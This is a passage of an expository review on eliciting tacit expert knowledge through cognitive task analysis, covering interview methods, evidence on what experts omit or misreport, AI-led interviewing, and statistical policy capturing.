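In the most complex version, the expert considers several options, one at a time. One commander had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass. The commander thought of the usual harness and realized it wouldn't work, then thought of another standard piece of equipment and rejected that too. The commander then thought through a third option, a ladder belt, and used it without ever comparing the three with one another.

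If experts mostly work this way, asking them to justify a choice among alternatives can prompt them to describe a comparison they never made. Asking how the situation looked to them makes more sense, and most CDM questions do this. But the evidence for the model came largely from interviews of the same kind, and a commander who weighed two options for a few seconds might have forgotten the rejected one by the time of the interview. An expert can also recognize a situation instantly and be wrong about it. Klein and MacGregor present the model as a description of how people manage to act reasonably under pressure, and accept that it doesn't guarantee the best result.

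### Four passes through one incident

The choice of incident matters because experts do routine work too automatically to describe it well, and in a completely new situation they are effectively novices. Klein and MacGregor therefore look for non-routine incidents that went well only because of the person's experience. They also welcome errors, which reveal how people use what they know. They prefer incidents from the previous three months, though they found people seemed to remember vivid ones well after a year or more.

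*Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024) describes the CDM interview as four "sweeps". In the first, the expert chooses an incident and tells the story from start to finish, while the interviewer interrupts only to bring the expert back to the subject. The expert must have made the decisions personally. In the earlier example, a software reviewer refused a small speed improvement because another team's program relied on the order of the records. A colleague who saw this could report it as a critical incident, but a CDM interviewer would need to talk to the reviewer.

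In the second sweep, the interviewer retells the story and asks the expert to correct it. They then draw up a timeline and mark the points where the expert's understanding changed or where someone might have acted differently. In a study of emergency commanders, Power and Alison asked each one to imagine a Hollywood film of the incident and name the scenes it would need. For the reviewer, these scenes might be opening the patch, noticing the change to the record order, and deciding to refuse it.

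The third sweep goes through the story again with set questions, or probes, at each of these points. The questions below come from Brown and colleagues' list, and the reviewer's answers are invented:

| Subject of the probe | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | "What were you looking at?" | The patch replaced a sorted list with an unsorted one. |
| Experience | "Were you reminded of any previous experiences?" | A similar change once broke the billing team's import. |
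| Missing information | "Was there any additional information that you would have liked?" | A list of the programs that read these records. |
| Other options | "Did you consider any other courses of action?" | Accepting the patch and sorting the records later. |
| Expectations | "What did you believe the consequences of your choice might be?" | The author would be annoyed, but billing would keep working. |

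From the incident report alone, a company would have learned that reviewers should think of other teams. The probes add a specific change to look for (an unsorted list replacing a sorted one) and a reason to look for it.

The fourth sweep consists of "what if" questions. In a study of how hospital consultants decided on referrals to intensive care, researchers asked them how a novice might have behaved, what they would do differently with hindsight, and what advice they would give someone in a similar position. Klein and MacGregor found it useful to ask what would have happened if the expert had not acted, because the answer shows what the expert expected. Answers about novices are less trustworthy, since an expert may have forgotten what being a novice was like. Interviewing some novices is a better check.

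Some of these questions are more likely than others to get reliable answers. Klein and MacGregor warn that "why" questions can encourage people to claim more insight into their own thinking than they have, yet Brown and colleagues' list includes a question about the main reasons for a decision. The reviewer's answer about the sorted list is easier to trust, because anyone can open the patch and see whether the list changed.

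Brown and colleagues respond to worries about faulty memory and rationalization by saying that the researcher's job in CTA is to understand how the expert reached a decision without judging it, not to establish exactly what happened or what the correct decision would have been. That is reasonable for studying how managers think, but someone writing a performance standard also needs to know whether using a cue leads to better work, which the interview can't show.

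There is some evidence that the accounts are at least stable. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) summarizes a review of the method, *Use of the critical decision method to elicit expert knowledge* (Hoffman, Crandall and Shadbolt, 1998). The review covers studies in which people described their incidents the same way three and five months after the first interview. This makes it less likely that they were improvising, although people can repeat a mistaken story for years.

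### Applied Cognitive Task Analysis

The CDM is hard to learn, and interviewers at Klein's company trained in it through a kind of apprenticeship. The US Navy wanted a version that its course designers could use without a background in psychology. *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997) describes the resulting method, which consists of three short interviews and a table for combining their findings.

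The first interview produces a task diagram. The expert divides the task into three to six steps and says which require difficult thinking. This usually takes 20 minutes or less and shows the interviewer where to spend the remaining time.

In the second interview, the knowledge audit, the interviewer asks for brief examples of several aspects of expertise, such as noticing what others miss, seeing the big picture, improvising, spotting anomalies and knowing when equipment is misleading. One question in Brown and colleagues' version is "Can you describe an instance where you spotted a deviation from the norm?" For each example, the interviewer asks which cues and strategies the expert used and why a newcomer would find it hard. The interviewer doesn't need to elicit one rich incident, which is the part of the CDM that new interviewers struggle with most.

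The third is the simulation interview, in which the interviewer supplies the incident. A scenario on paper is enough if it is challenging. The expert identifies the main events and decisions. For each one, the expert describes the actions to take, the state of the situation, the critical cues and the errors an inexperienced person might make. One fire commander listed signs that a building might collapse, such as cracking walls, groaning floors and metal girders that click and pop, and warned against ventilating the attic because that would draw the fire upward. When several experts work through the same scenario, the analyst can also see where they disagree.

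Finally, the analyst brings the interviews together in a cognitive demands table. These two rows are condensed from Militello and colleagues' example about firefighting:

| Difficult element | Why it is difficult | Common error | Cues and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing where to search after an explosion | For most other incidents, the rule is to start at the source | Starting at the source | Start where victims are most likely to be, check the safety data sheets for dangerous chemicals, and allow for further explosions |
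| Finding victims in a burning building | There are many distracting noises, including the searcher's own breathing | Mistaking one's own breathing for a victim's | Stop with your partner, hold your breath, and listen for crying, talking or objects being knocked over |

The first row is especially useful because it records an exception to a rule that is usually right. Someone who had learned only the rule would confidently go to the wrong part of the building in this case.

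### Testing the simplified method

Militello and colleagues tested ACTA with 23 graduate students who had no experience of CTA or of the jobs they would study. Twelve interviewed fire commanders about sizing up a fire, and the other 11 interviewed Navy electronic warfare technicians about working out which signals were threats. All 23 attended a two-hour introduction to CTA. The researchers then matched them on age, gender and education and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group attended a further six-hour workshop on ACTA, while the other was told to interview however seemed best.

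Each student led one interview and observed another. In a four-hour session within the following week, the students filled in a cognitive demands table, wrote at least ten learning objectives and revised a training manual. Experts in each job then rated this material, and two of the researchers coded how much of each table was about thinking, without knowing which group had produced it. The results for the ACTA group were:

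| Measure | Firefighting | Electronic warfare |
|---|---|---|
| Table items that concerned thinking | 92% | 94% |
| Table content that only experienced people were likely to know | 95% | 90% |
| Learning objectives rated at least somewhat important | 95% | 83% |
| Learning objectives rated accurate | 92% | 54% |
| Manual changes rated at least somewhat important | 70% | 93% |
| Manual changes rated accurate | 89% | 65% |

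Most of these figures are impressive for beginners. Militello and colleagues attribute the low accuracy in electronic warfare to its technical language, since the raters could sometimes tell what a student meant even when the wording was wrong. But an accuracy of 54 percent means an expert would have to correct nearly half the objectives before anyone could use them.

The students trained in ACTA felt more confident about leading an interview, averaging 4.18 on a five-point scale against 3.25 for the students without this training, but the researchers found few other differences between the groups. The groups were small and some students were much better interviewers than others, so the study could easily have missed a real advantage. The students without ACTA training had still learned about CTA and the cognitive demands table in the introduction, and some may have used the table's headings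 to plan their questions. The study therefore suggests that beginners can collect useful material once they know what to look for, but it doesn't show that ACTA's particular questions help them do it.

The two electronic warfare experts agreed on the importance of only 34.2 percent of the manual changes, apparently because they had served on different types of ships and taught different courses. The researchers used the ratings of the expert with more recent and extensive experience at sea. The figures in the electronic warfare column might have been quite different if they had used the other expert's ratings.

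The students mostly listed different items, which is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to base a standard on such interviews. The researchers tried to measure the overlap but gave up because they couldn't decide whether, for example, "look of the smoke" and "color and movement of smoke" were the same cue. Each student had heard only two experts, fewer than the three to five the researchers recommend, so more interviews might have made the lists more similar. Militello and colleagues also suspected that ACTA yields more superficial information than the full CDM, but had not measured the loss.

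### What neonatal nurses notice

Some of the best-known CDM studies concern nurses in neonatal intensive care. In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) studied how these nurses detect necrotizing enterocolitis, an infection that destroys part of the bowel, mostly in babies with a low birth weight. It killed 20 to 40 percent of the babies who developed it, and survival depended on catching it early. Early detection is difficult because nearly every early sign also appears in babies without the disease.

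Militello's team interviewed 19 nurses from three hospitals. Fourteen were highly experienced, with an average of ten years in neonatal intensive care, and nurse managers had nominated them as experts in assessing patients. The other five had worked in neonatal intensive care for one to three years. Each nurse described a case in which they had correctly suspected the disease and, where possible, a false alarm and a case they had missed or mistaken for something else. The false alarms and misses are valuable because a list of signs drawn only from correct suspicions would not show how often the same signs mislead.

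The researchers divided the incidents wherever a nurse's assessment changed, which gave 117 assessments, and recorded the cues and level of concern in each. On a sample of 24 assessments, agreement between two coders (kappa) was about 0.81 for both cues and concern, but only 0.50 for the nurses' actions.

Nursing textbooks listed many signs of the disease but often didn't separate early signs from late ones, and they concentrated on the abdomen. The nurses considered the whole baby. They looked for early bowel signs, such as a growing girth or traces of blood in the stool, and for signs of infection, including changes in color or activity, unstable temperature, a greater need for oxygen, and more frequent pauses in breathing or slowing of the heart. These last two signs featured in 58 percent of the assessments at the third of four levels of concern.

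From the interviews, Militello put together a guide to how the nurses combined the signs:

- With one or two early bowel signs, an experienced nurse begins to suspect the disease and looks for further signs of bowel trouble or infection.
- With two or more early bowel signs and signs of infection, the nurse usually alerts a doctor or the charge nurse, so that the baby's feeds can be stopped and a doctor can examine the baby.
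- With any late sign, such as a hard or discolored abdomen or obvious blood in the stool, the nurse calls the doctor immediately.

A new nurse, or an AI agent monitoring patient records, could follow much of this. But one of the infection signs is "look of the baby". The interviews established that nurses use this sign, but didn't produce a description of it that a newcomer could apply. Polanyi described the same difficulty with recognizing a face.

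Militello was surprised to find few differences between the two groups' strategies, and suggested that two years of nursing may be enough to learn the strategies. With five nurses in the smaller group, the study could have detected only large differences. It also compared what nurses said they did, so the experienced nurses may still have been quicker or more accurate at the bedside. The guide is therefore better evidence of how competent nurses assess a baby than of what makes some of them excellent.

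The 1995 paper doesn't report a test of the guide on new patients. Defenders of the method usually cite an evaluation from related studies by Beth Crandall and colleagues, published between 1989 and 1993. According to Militello's summary of the review by Hoffman and colleagues, an independent group of nurses judged the findings of CDM interviews accurate, useful and specific, and the findings included expertise missing from existing training materials. This is good evidence that other nurses recognized the findings as true, but it doesn't show whether nurses who learned them caught more infections.

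### Training doctors to recognize sepsis

A later project at Cincinnati Children's Hospital went further and turned interviews about sepsis into training. Sepsis is a response to infection that can cause organs to fail, and its early symptoms are also easy to miss. Militello trained a team of clinicians and behavioral researchers to conduct CDM interviews. The team interviewed four interns, four senior residents and six faculty physicians, and collected accounts of 23 incidents.

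The analysts listed the cues in each incident and found that simulation training rarely included some of the important ones because they are hard to reproduce on a mannequin. The trainers therefore wrapped the mannequin's hands and feet in ice to imitate poor circulation, and used videos to show how quickly color returned to the skin after someone pressed it. They also started the scenarios at an earlier stage of sepsis than usual, because the interviews had shown how easily doctors overlook a slow decline. One of the six scenarios at first looked like a simple loss of fluid, and another was a heart rhythm disorder that doctors could mistake for sepsis.

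Before the hospital adopted the training, 18 physicians each went through three sepsis scenarios. They recognized sepsis in 19 of the 54 simulations (35 percent). Experts' odds of recognizing it were 2.6 times those of novices, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so the result is compatible with a large advantage for experts, no advantage, or novices doing better.

This study compared experts with novices, so it did not measure the effect of the training. Militello's evidence for that effect is the hospital's experience. The hospital now runs the sepsis scenarios in 45 two-hour sessions a year, and faculty members say that residents have become better at recognizing sepsis. Staff missed several cases in units where trained residents didn't work. Militello calls this a natural experiment but admits that "we cannot know for certain". Those units also differed in their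 patients and staff, among other things, so the missed cases are weak evidence that the training works. These results don't establish Militello's claim that the training has improved patient outcomes.

The case for CTA-based training in general is stronger. Brown and colleagues cite a 2013 meta-analysis by Tofel-Grehl and Feldon, which combined 20 studies and found an average benefit of 0.87 standard deviations. This is a large effect for any kind of teaching, and it suggests that the interviews often recover something learners can use. The finding is less relevant to grading, because a training course can succeed without covering everything an evaluator would need to check.

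### Hours and skill

A single CDM interview takes up to two hours, and preparation can take several weeks if the analyst doesn't know the field. Power and Alison's study of 31 emergency commanders produced more than 51 hours of recordings to code. ACTA takes less time. In its evaluation, each student spent about 18 hours on training, interviews and analysis, but covered only two experts and one part of a job.

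Even the simplified interviews require skill. Militello and colleagues found that no rigid set of rules is enough to conduct them. The interviewer has to recognize when an answer contains a cue or a judgment and decide whether it needs more detail. In their workshops, some people learned this quickly while others needed a lot of individual help.

### AI models as interviewers

Language models could make these interviews much shorter. *Cognitive Task Analysis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Johnson, 2025) describes a comparison by Van den Bent and colleagues of AI-led and human-led interviews about transportation tasks. The AI-led interviews took 10 minutes and the human-led ones took 35. But the structured lists of concepts from the AI-led interviews lacked about 20 to 30 percent of the categories found in the human-led ones. On average, the expert had never mentioned 19 to 32 percent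 of the AI-generated content.

These figures are second-hand and concern models from 2025 or earlier, so they are probably a poor guide to the error rates of current models. The invented content is more troubling than the gaps, because a further interview may fill a gap, but an expert reviewer could miss a plausible invented cue and let it into the standard.

Newer systems plan their questions more carefully. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, give their AI interviewer an explicit goal:

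U = αC − βL + γE

Here C is how well the interview covers the planned topics, L is the burden on the participant, such as the interview's length, and E is how well the interview covers relevant topics that come up along the way. The researcher sets the weights α, β and γ. Every few turns, the system simulates several ways the conversation might continue and favors those with the highest expected value of U.

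Anugraha and colleagues tested SparkMe by having it interview 70 people in seven professions about how AI was changing their work. People from the same occupations rated its interviews as better and more adaptive than another AI interviewer's, and specialists in qualitative research found that it probed more effectively. The study didn't compare it with a human interviewer, and its interviews weren't about critical decisions. A CDM interviewer deliberately returns to the same story several times. SparkMe's cost term would discourage this unless the researcher gave the term a low weight or included the probes in the planned topics.

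Software engineers face a similar problem when they interview clients about what a new program should do. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) notes that clients' preferences are often tacit and take considerable effort to draw out, and *ReqElicitGym* (2026) found little earlier work on how well models interview over many turns. *LLMREI* (2025), one of the few direct comparisons with people, used a checklist of common mistakes to score AI interviewers and 18 interviews by students with some training. Students are a modest standard, and an interviewer can avoid every mistake on the checklist but still fail to follow up on a vague answer such as "look of the baby".

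Models can also write the questions for a human to ask. In *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025), AI-written questions were broadly comparable to human ones, but a generic question about potential partners missed a crucial consideration that an expert in the field would have included. The paper recommends that users still plan for a facilitator and a realistic amount of time, because the expert has to think carefully to answer the questions.

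## How much do experts leave out or misreport?

Experts describing their job can leave out something that matters or give a reason that didn't affect their decision. Researchers have measured omissions mostly in surgery, by comparing what surgeons say about an operation with a list of its steps. The best-known evidence of false reasons comes from experiments in which students and shoppers confidently gave wrong explanations for their choices.

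### Why practice makes knowledge hard to report

A skill becomes automatic when a person can perform it with little conscious attention. Beginners work from facts and instructions they have to keep in mind. With practice, the steps merge and the person no longer has to think about each one. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, describe this as a change from declarative knowledge (knowing facts) to procedural knowledge (knowing how to perform a task), which operates faster than conscious thought.

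In Ericsson and Simon's (1980) model, described in *Verbal Reports as Data*, people can report the information they are attending to because it is in short-term memory. Once a process is automatic, few or none of its intermediate results reach short-term memory, so people can report little of what happens between its start and its outcome.

Suppose a new software reviewer looks up every program that uses a list, checks whether any of them relies on the list's order, and concludes that a patch is unsafe. That reviewer can describe all three steps. An experienced reviewer may look at the same patch and just know that it will break the billing import, and so may remember only the conclusion.

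### What surgeons leave out

A cricothyrotomy is an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three experts teaching it and then interviewed them. In each interview, the surgeon first described the procedure unprompted and then answered CTA questions. The researchers also interviewed three other surgeons and drew up a reference list of 46 steps. While teaching, the three experts left out more than half of it on average:

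| Type of step | Steps on the list | Average number omitted | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |

The surgeons often mentioned an action without explaining how to do it. They explained how for only 13 percent of the actions on the list. In the interviews, they described 44 percent of all the steps unprompted and 66 percent after the interviewer's questions. On average, surgeons added about 11 steps when questioned but still left out about 15.

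The gap here probably has little to do with teachers skipping steps on purpose to avoid overwhelming a student, as they sometimes do. The surgeons described only 20 of the 46 steps when recalling the procedure for a researcher, and the omission figures imply that they described about 18 while teaching.

An earlier study by Sullivan and colleagues found similar gaps in the teaching of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Three surgeons, all with a reputation as outstanding teachers, demonstrated it to junior doctors. The researchers had told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. The table shows how much of the checklists each surgeon covered:

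| | Steps: what to do | Steps: how to do it | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The checklists mix very different kinds of knowledge. A surgeon who doesn't mention getting the patient's consent or checking that the equipment works could easily have done so, and may have thought it too obvious. Another item is deciding how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm, but the checklist doesn't describe what too much pressure feels like. A surgeon could therefore cover every item and still leave out the most difficult part.

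Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a shunt, or temporary bypass, in the main artery of the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory, five had instruments and visual aids in front of them, and one, chosen at random, had a full cognitive task analysis interview. The other nine omitted nearly 70 percent of the necessary decisions. The interview produced a description about 70 percent more complete and accurate than the others, but because only one surgeon was interviewed this way, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the method and how much from the surgeon.

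The evidence doesn't support a general percentage, although figures like these have become a rule of thumb. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, for example, states that medical experts typically fail to describe about 70 percent of critical decisions. In the cricothyrotomy study, the figure for decisions comes from three surgeons and a list of five decisions. The colonoscopy study relied on one analyst, and the paper gives the number of decisions as both 14 and 16 (only 16 fits Surgeon B's 25 percent). It is reasonable to conclude that experts often leave out half or more of what a careful interviewer would want, but the exact percentage will depend on the task and on how finely researchers divide it into steps.

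It is also unclear how much of this is due to automaticity. None of these studies compared the experts with less experienced surgeons, who should omit less if practice causes the omissions. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, point out that even expert surgeons don't often perform cricothyrotomies. Positioning a patient or making an incision may be automatic for any surgeon, but the experts may have omitted some steps because they rarely had reason to think about this operation.

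### The steps that nobody mentions

A more basic problem is that the reference lists also come from interviews. To make one for cricothyrotomy, Campbell and colleagues interviewed six trauma surgeons separately, wrote up each account and had the surgeon correct it. Then they merged the accounts and sent the result to all six to review again. A step gets onto such a list only if someone mentions it. If every surgeon makes some small adjustment without noticing, it will be missing from both the list and the surgeons' accounts, so the researchers won't count it as an omission.

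If the operation really had 60 steps, 14 of which no surgeon had ever put into words, the 31 steps that the average surgeon described after prompting would be 52 percent of the total instead of about two thirds. A list can also be too long if it includes one surgeon's habits that the operation doesn't require, in which case some of the "omissions" would be harmless.

Interviewing several experts helps if they forget different things. Sullivan and colleagues chose three because research in other fields suggested that a valid cognitive task analysis needs two to five, but they didn't know whether this was true of surgery. In 1994, Chao and Salvendy studied how the number of experts affects the knowledge recovered in diagnosis, debugging and interpretation tasks.

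A calculation shows why another expert soon adds little. If each expert describes a share p of the steps, and experts forget steps independently of one another, then n experts together will cover 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of the steps. The first two columns of results below use the cricothyrotomy figures for p. The last column is hypothetical and assumes that a fifth of the steps are automatic for everyone, so no expert ever mentions them, while each expert still describes 66 percent of the total.

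| Experts | Unprompted (44% each) | Prompted (66% each) | Prompted, with a fifth of the steps out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 69% | 88% | 78% |
| 3 | 82% | 96% | 80% |
| 4 | 90% | 99% | 80% |

In the last column, the third expert adds only about two percentage points. A researcher who stopped there because the gain was so small would not know that a fifth of the procedure was still missing. Experts who trained or work together are especially likely to have the same blind spots, and all three colonoscopy surgeons came from one institution. More interviews can't recover a step that no expert can report. This is one reason to infer experts' knowledge from their behavior instead, as *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) proposes.

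### Confident reasons that are wrong

A rubric is incomplete when experts leave out knowledge they use. When they invent knowledge, good work can fail the rubric for lacking something that never affected their judgment. Builders of expert systems also had trouble with invented rules.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In one experiment, 52 passersby examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right nearly four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave the pair's position as a reason, and when asked whether position could have had an effect, almost everyone denied it.

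In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words, some of which were meant to influence their answers to later questions. For example, "ocean-moon" was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10 to 20 percent. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

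The psychologist Norman Maier had found something similar in 1931. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold both at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third said the hint had helped, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that hint and denied that the real one had played any part.

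Nisbett and Wilson think that people in these situations don't look back at what happened in their minds. They ask themselves what would plausibly cause such a choice, and report that. If so, someone who wasn't there should be able to give the same answers. In a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counselor and rated her on four qualities. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the file described her as attractive or mentioned that she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then reported how each detail had influenced their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would influence them. The table shows how the readers' reports correlated with those guesses and with the details' true effects:

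| Rating | Correlation with outsiders' guesses | Correlation with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, where most people know what is supposed to count, and the outsiders were just as accurate about it. Each correlation covers only five details, so one odd result could change it a lot. Critics who reanalyzed the data argued that the readers had some access to their own reasoning.

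An interviewer could use the same check by asking people who have never done the job to guess what the expert will say. If they guess correctly, the expert may still be right, but the interviewer hasn't learned anything that takes expertise to know. Outsiders could guess "good code is readable", but probably not the reviewer's earlier remark about the sorted list.

In another experiment, students watched an interview with a college teacher who was either warm or cold, and then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent, which were essentially the same in both versions. Most who saw the warm version found these qualities attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their overall opinion of him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version said that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. An expert might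 make the same mistake by blaming a report's structure for a dislike that came from something else, and the rubric would then include a criterion about structure.

These results have several limits. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they add that their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The students who named Tide may also have been partly right, because a word pair could make the answer more likely without being its main cause. Finally, the participants weren't experts explaining skilled work, and a surgeon has far more reason to notice what affects an operation than a shopper has to notice the position of a pair of stockings.

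### Which reports can be trusted

Ericsson and Simon accept that people give false reasons, but they attribute many of the errors to the questions. People who are asked about information they never attended to have to infer an answer. Their reports are much more reliable when they are asked about something they did attend to and little time has passed.

The safest method is to have people think aloud as they work, because they only have to say what they are already thinking. This shouldn't change how they think unless the instructions ask for something they would otherwise ignore, such as the reasons for each move. Asking about a specific task right after it relies on memory, but the memory is fresh. A general question after many trials, such as "How did you do these tasks?", is riskier because people may piece together an answer from whatever they remember.

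The content of an answer also helps show whether someone is remembering. Suppose a researcher asks a person whether they solved a problem by breaking it into smaller goals. A "yes" is weak evidence, since anyone could say it without remembering. If the person immediately describes specific goals that suit the problem and match other evidence of how they solved it, they are probably remembering.

A CDM interview meets these standards only in part. It deals with one real incident and asks what the expert was looking at, which the expert usually attended to. But it may take place months later and may also ask for reasons. The two sides largely agree about how well people report their reasons. Ericsson and Simon cite the finding that people who explain their motives afterward are no more accurate than observers, and Nisbett and Wilson allow that people might report accurately if they were interrupted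 during a process and had been trained to pay attention to it.

Following Ericsson and Simon's advice makes it less likely that experts will make things up, but they can still leave out steps they do automatically. They don't notice these steps, so they don't mention them when thinking aloud, which may be why the colonoscopy surgeons left out so much. Prompting recovers more, but a surgeon asked about an unnoticed step may be working out what a surgeon ought to do rather than remembering what they did.

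The scoring in the cricothyrotomy study partly protects against this, because a step raised a surgeon's score only if it was on the reference list. This excludes steps that one person made up, unless they were also on the list, but not a plausible belief that all the surgeons learned during training. In the job applicant study, the readers and outsiders agreed closely with one another about liking, and both groups were wrong.

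### Incomplete accounts can still improve performance

Training studies provide the best evidence that CTA recovers something useful despite these errors. In Tofel-Grehl and Feldon's meta-analysis, the average benefit was large enough that a typical person with CTA-based training would do better than about 81 percent of those with the comparison training, assuming scores follow a normal distribution. But effects varied substantially with the CTA method and the type of training, and there were few studies, so the average is a poor guide to how much any particular course would benefit.

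The average probably also overstates the value of the interviews themselves. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, note that earlier studies did not separate the source of a course's content from the course's design. If a CTA-based course is also better organized, its students may do better because of that. Small studies with disappointing results are also less likely to be published. Some studies have no comparison group. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* includes five that measured procedural knowledge only before and after CTA-based training. All five found a significant improvement, but almost any competent course would produce one.

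Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to learn cricothyrotomy from either a CTA-based course or the usual one. Five surgeons who didn't know which course each person had taken then watched them perform the procedure on a model. The CTA group averaged 17.75 out of 19 on a checklist, compared with 15.14 for the others, a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations. The CTA group was also more confident, although the paper's breakdown of the confidence scores lists groups of 10 and 21 people instead of the 12 and 14 in the trial. The groups did not differ significantly on a test of what they knew about the procedure.

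The checklist came from the same interviews as the course, and the CTA group had practiced with an aid based on the checklist. Their instructor was one of the surgeons interviewed. Part of the group's advantage may therefore come from knowing what the examiners would look for, or from the instructor. A fairer test would use a checklist written by surgeons who had no part in the course, or measure how patients fared.

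Students who took the usual course still completed about 80 percent of the checklist, which is surprisingly high if surgeons leave out half of what they know when they teach. But these students had also watched a demonstration, practiced on a model and received feedback, so they could have picked up steps that the instructor never mentioned. An AI agent that gets only a written version of the expert's account has fewer ways to fill the gaps, unless its developers also give it examples of good work or feedback on its own attempts.

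## Can standards be inferred from what experts do instead of what they say?

Many workplaces keep records of thousands of decisions that experts made but can't explain. An analyst can try to infer the standard behind those decisions from the records. Psychologists have done this with statistics for decades, and researchers now also use language models.

### Policy capturing

In what psychologists call policy capturing, an expert judges many cases, with the same set of numerical cues available for each, and a regression finds the weights on those cues that most closely reproduce the judgments. Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) traces the idea to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later US vice president, who suggested using a statistical model to find out "what is on the corn judge's mind".

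Suppose a software reviewer scores 200 patches out of 10, and the regression produces this equation (the figures are invented):

score = 5 + 1 × (tests added) − 0.02 × (unnecessary lines changed)

Under this model, a patch with two tests and 50 unnecessary lines would score 5 + 2 − 1 = 6. The reviewer may not add up points when judging a patch. The psychologist Paul Hoffman called such models "paramorphic" because they simulate a judge's verdicts without describing the thinking that produced them.

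The lens model, which grew out of Egon Brunswik's research on perception, gives a way to compare a judge with such an equation. People usually can't observe what they want to know, such as whether a patient is psychotic. They have to combine imperfectly related cues into one judgment, much as a lens focuses rays of light. An analyst can use the same cues to predict both the truth and the judge's verdicts, and then compare the two sets of predictions.

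Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, did this for 29 clinical psychologists. They had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Every patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, which Goldberg treated as the truth. The lens model equation breaks down the accuracy of a judge like this:

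r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

| Symbol | Meaning | Average judge |
|---|---|---|
| r_a | Accuracy: the correlation between the judge's ratings and the truth | 0.28 |
| R_e | How well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth | 0.46 |
| R_s | How well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge's ratings | 0.77 |
| G | How closely the predictions of those two weighted sums agree | 0.68 |
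| C | The correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, which reflects any valid judgment that a weighted sum can't express | 0.08 |

The first part is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 ≈ 0.24, and the second is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 ≈ 0.05. Their sum is about 0.29, which differs from the actual 0.28 only because the inputs are rounded averages.

Replacing the judge with the equation that captures the judge's policy raises R_s to 1, because a weighted sum predicts its own output perfectly. The second part then disappears, and accuracy is G × R_e = 0.68 × 0.46 ≈ 0.31, slightly better than the psychologist whose ratings produced the equation. Discarding the judge's subtler insights lowers accuracy by 0.05, but being consistent raises it by 0.07.

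### Why a model can beat the person it copies

People get tired, bored and distracted, so they judge the same case differently on different days. Goldberg thinks a model of a judge does better than the judge because it keeps the judge's policy without these random errors. Psychologists call replacing a judge with such a model "judgmental bootstrapping." By Dawes's count, the models outperformed 26 of the 29 psychologists, and Goldberg found that the method still worked when the models were built from a small set of cases and compared with the judges on new ones.

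Averaging several experts' ratings also reduces random error. When Goldberg averaged all 29 ratings of each patient, the panel's accuracy was 0.35, higher than that of the typical model and of a model of the panel itself (0.33). A company with several experts may therefore gain more from averaging their scores than from modeling one of them. Bootstrapping also does little to improve poor judgment. The least accurate psychologist scored 0.14, and the least accurate model scored 0.16.

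Dawes knew of one published exception, in which experts outperformed models of their own judgments. In 1976 Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers correctly classified an average of 74 percent of the firms, compared with 72 percent for their models. Goldberg then rescaled some financial ratios that had skewed distributions and modeled the officers again, and 72 percent of the new models beat the officers they were based on. The way an analyst codes the cues can evidently determine whether experts or their models do better.

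Later meta-analyses also found that models outperformed judges on average. In 2008, Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth combined lens model statistics from 249 judgment tasks. A 2016 meta-analysis by Esther Kaufmann and Werner Wittmann found that the models' advantage was larger when there was an objective outcome to predict than when the criterion was itself a subjective judgment. The criterion is usually subjective when someone is writing a standard for good work.

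### The case for equal weights

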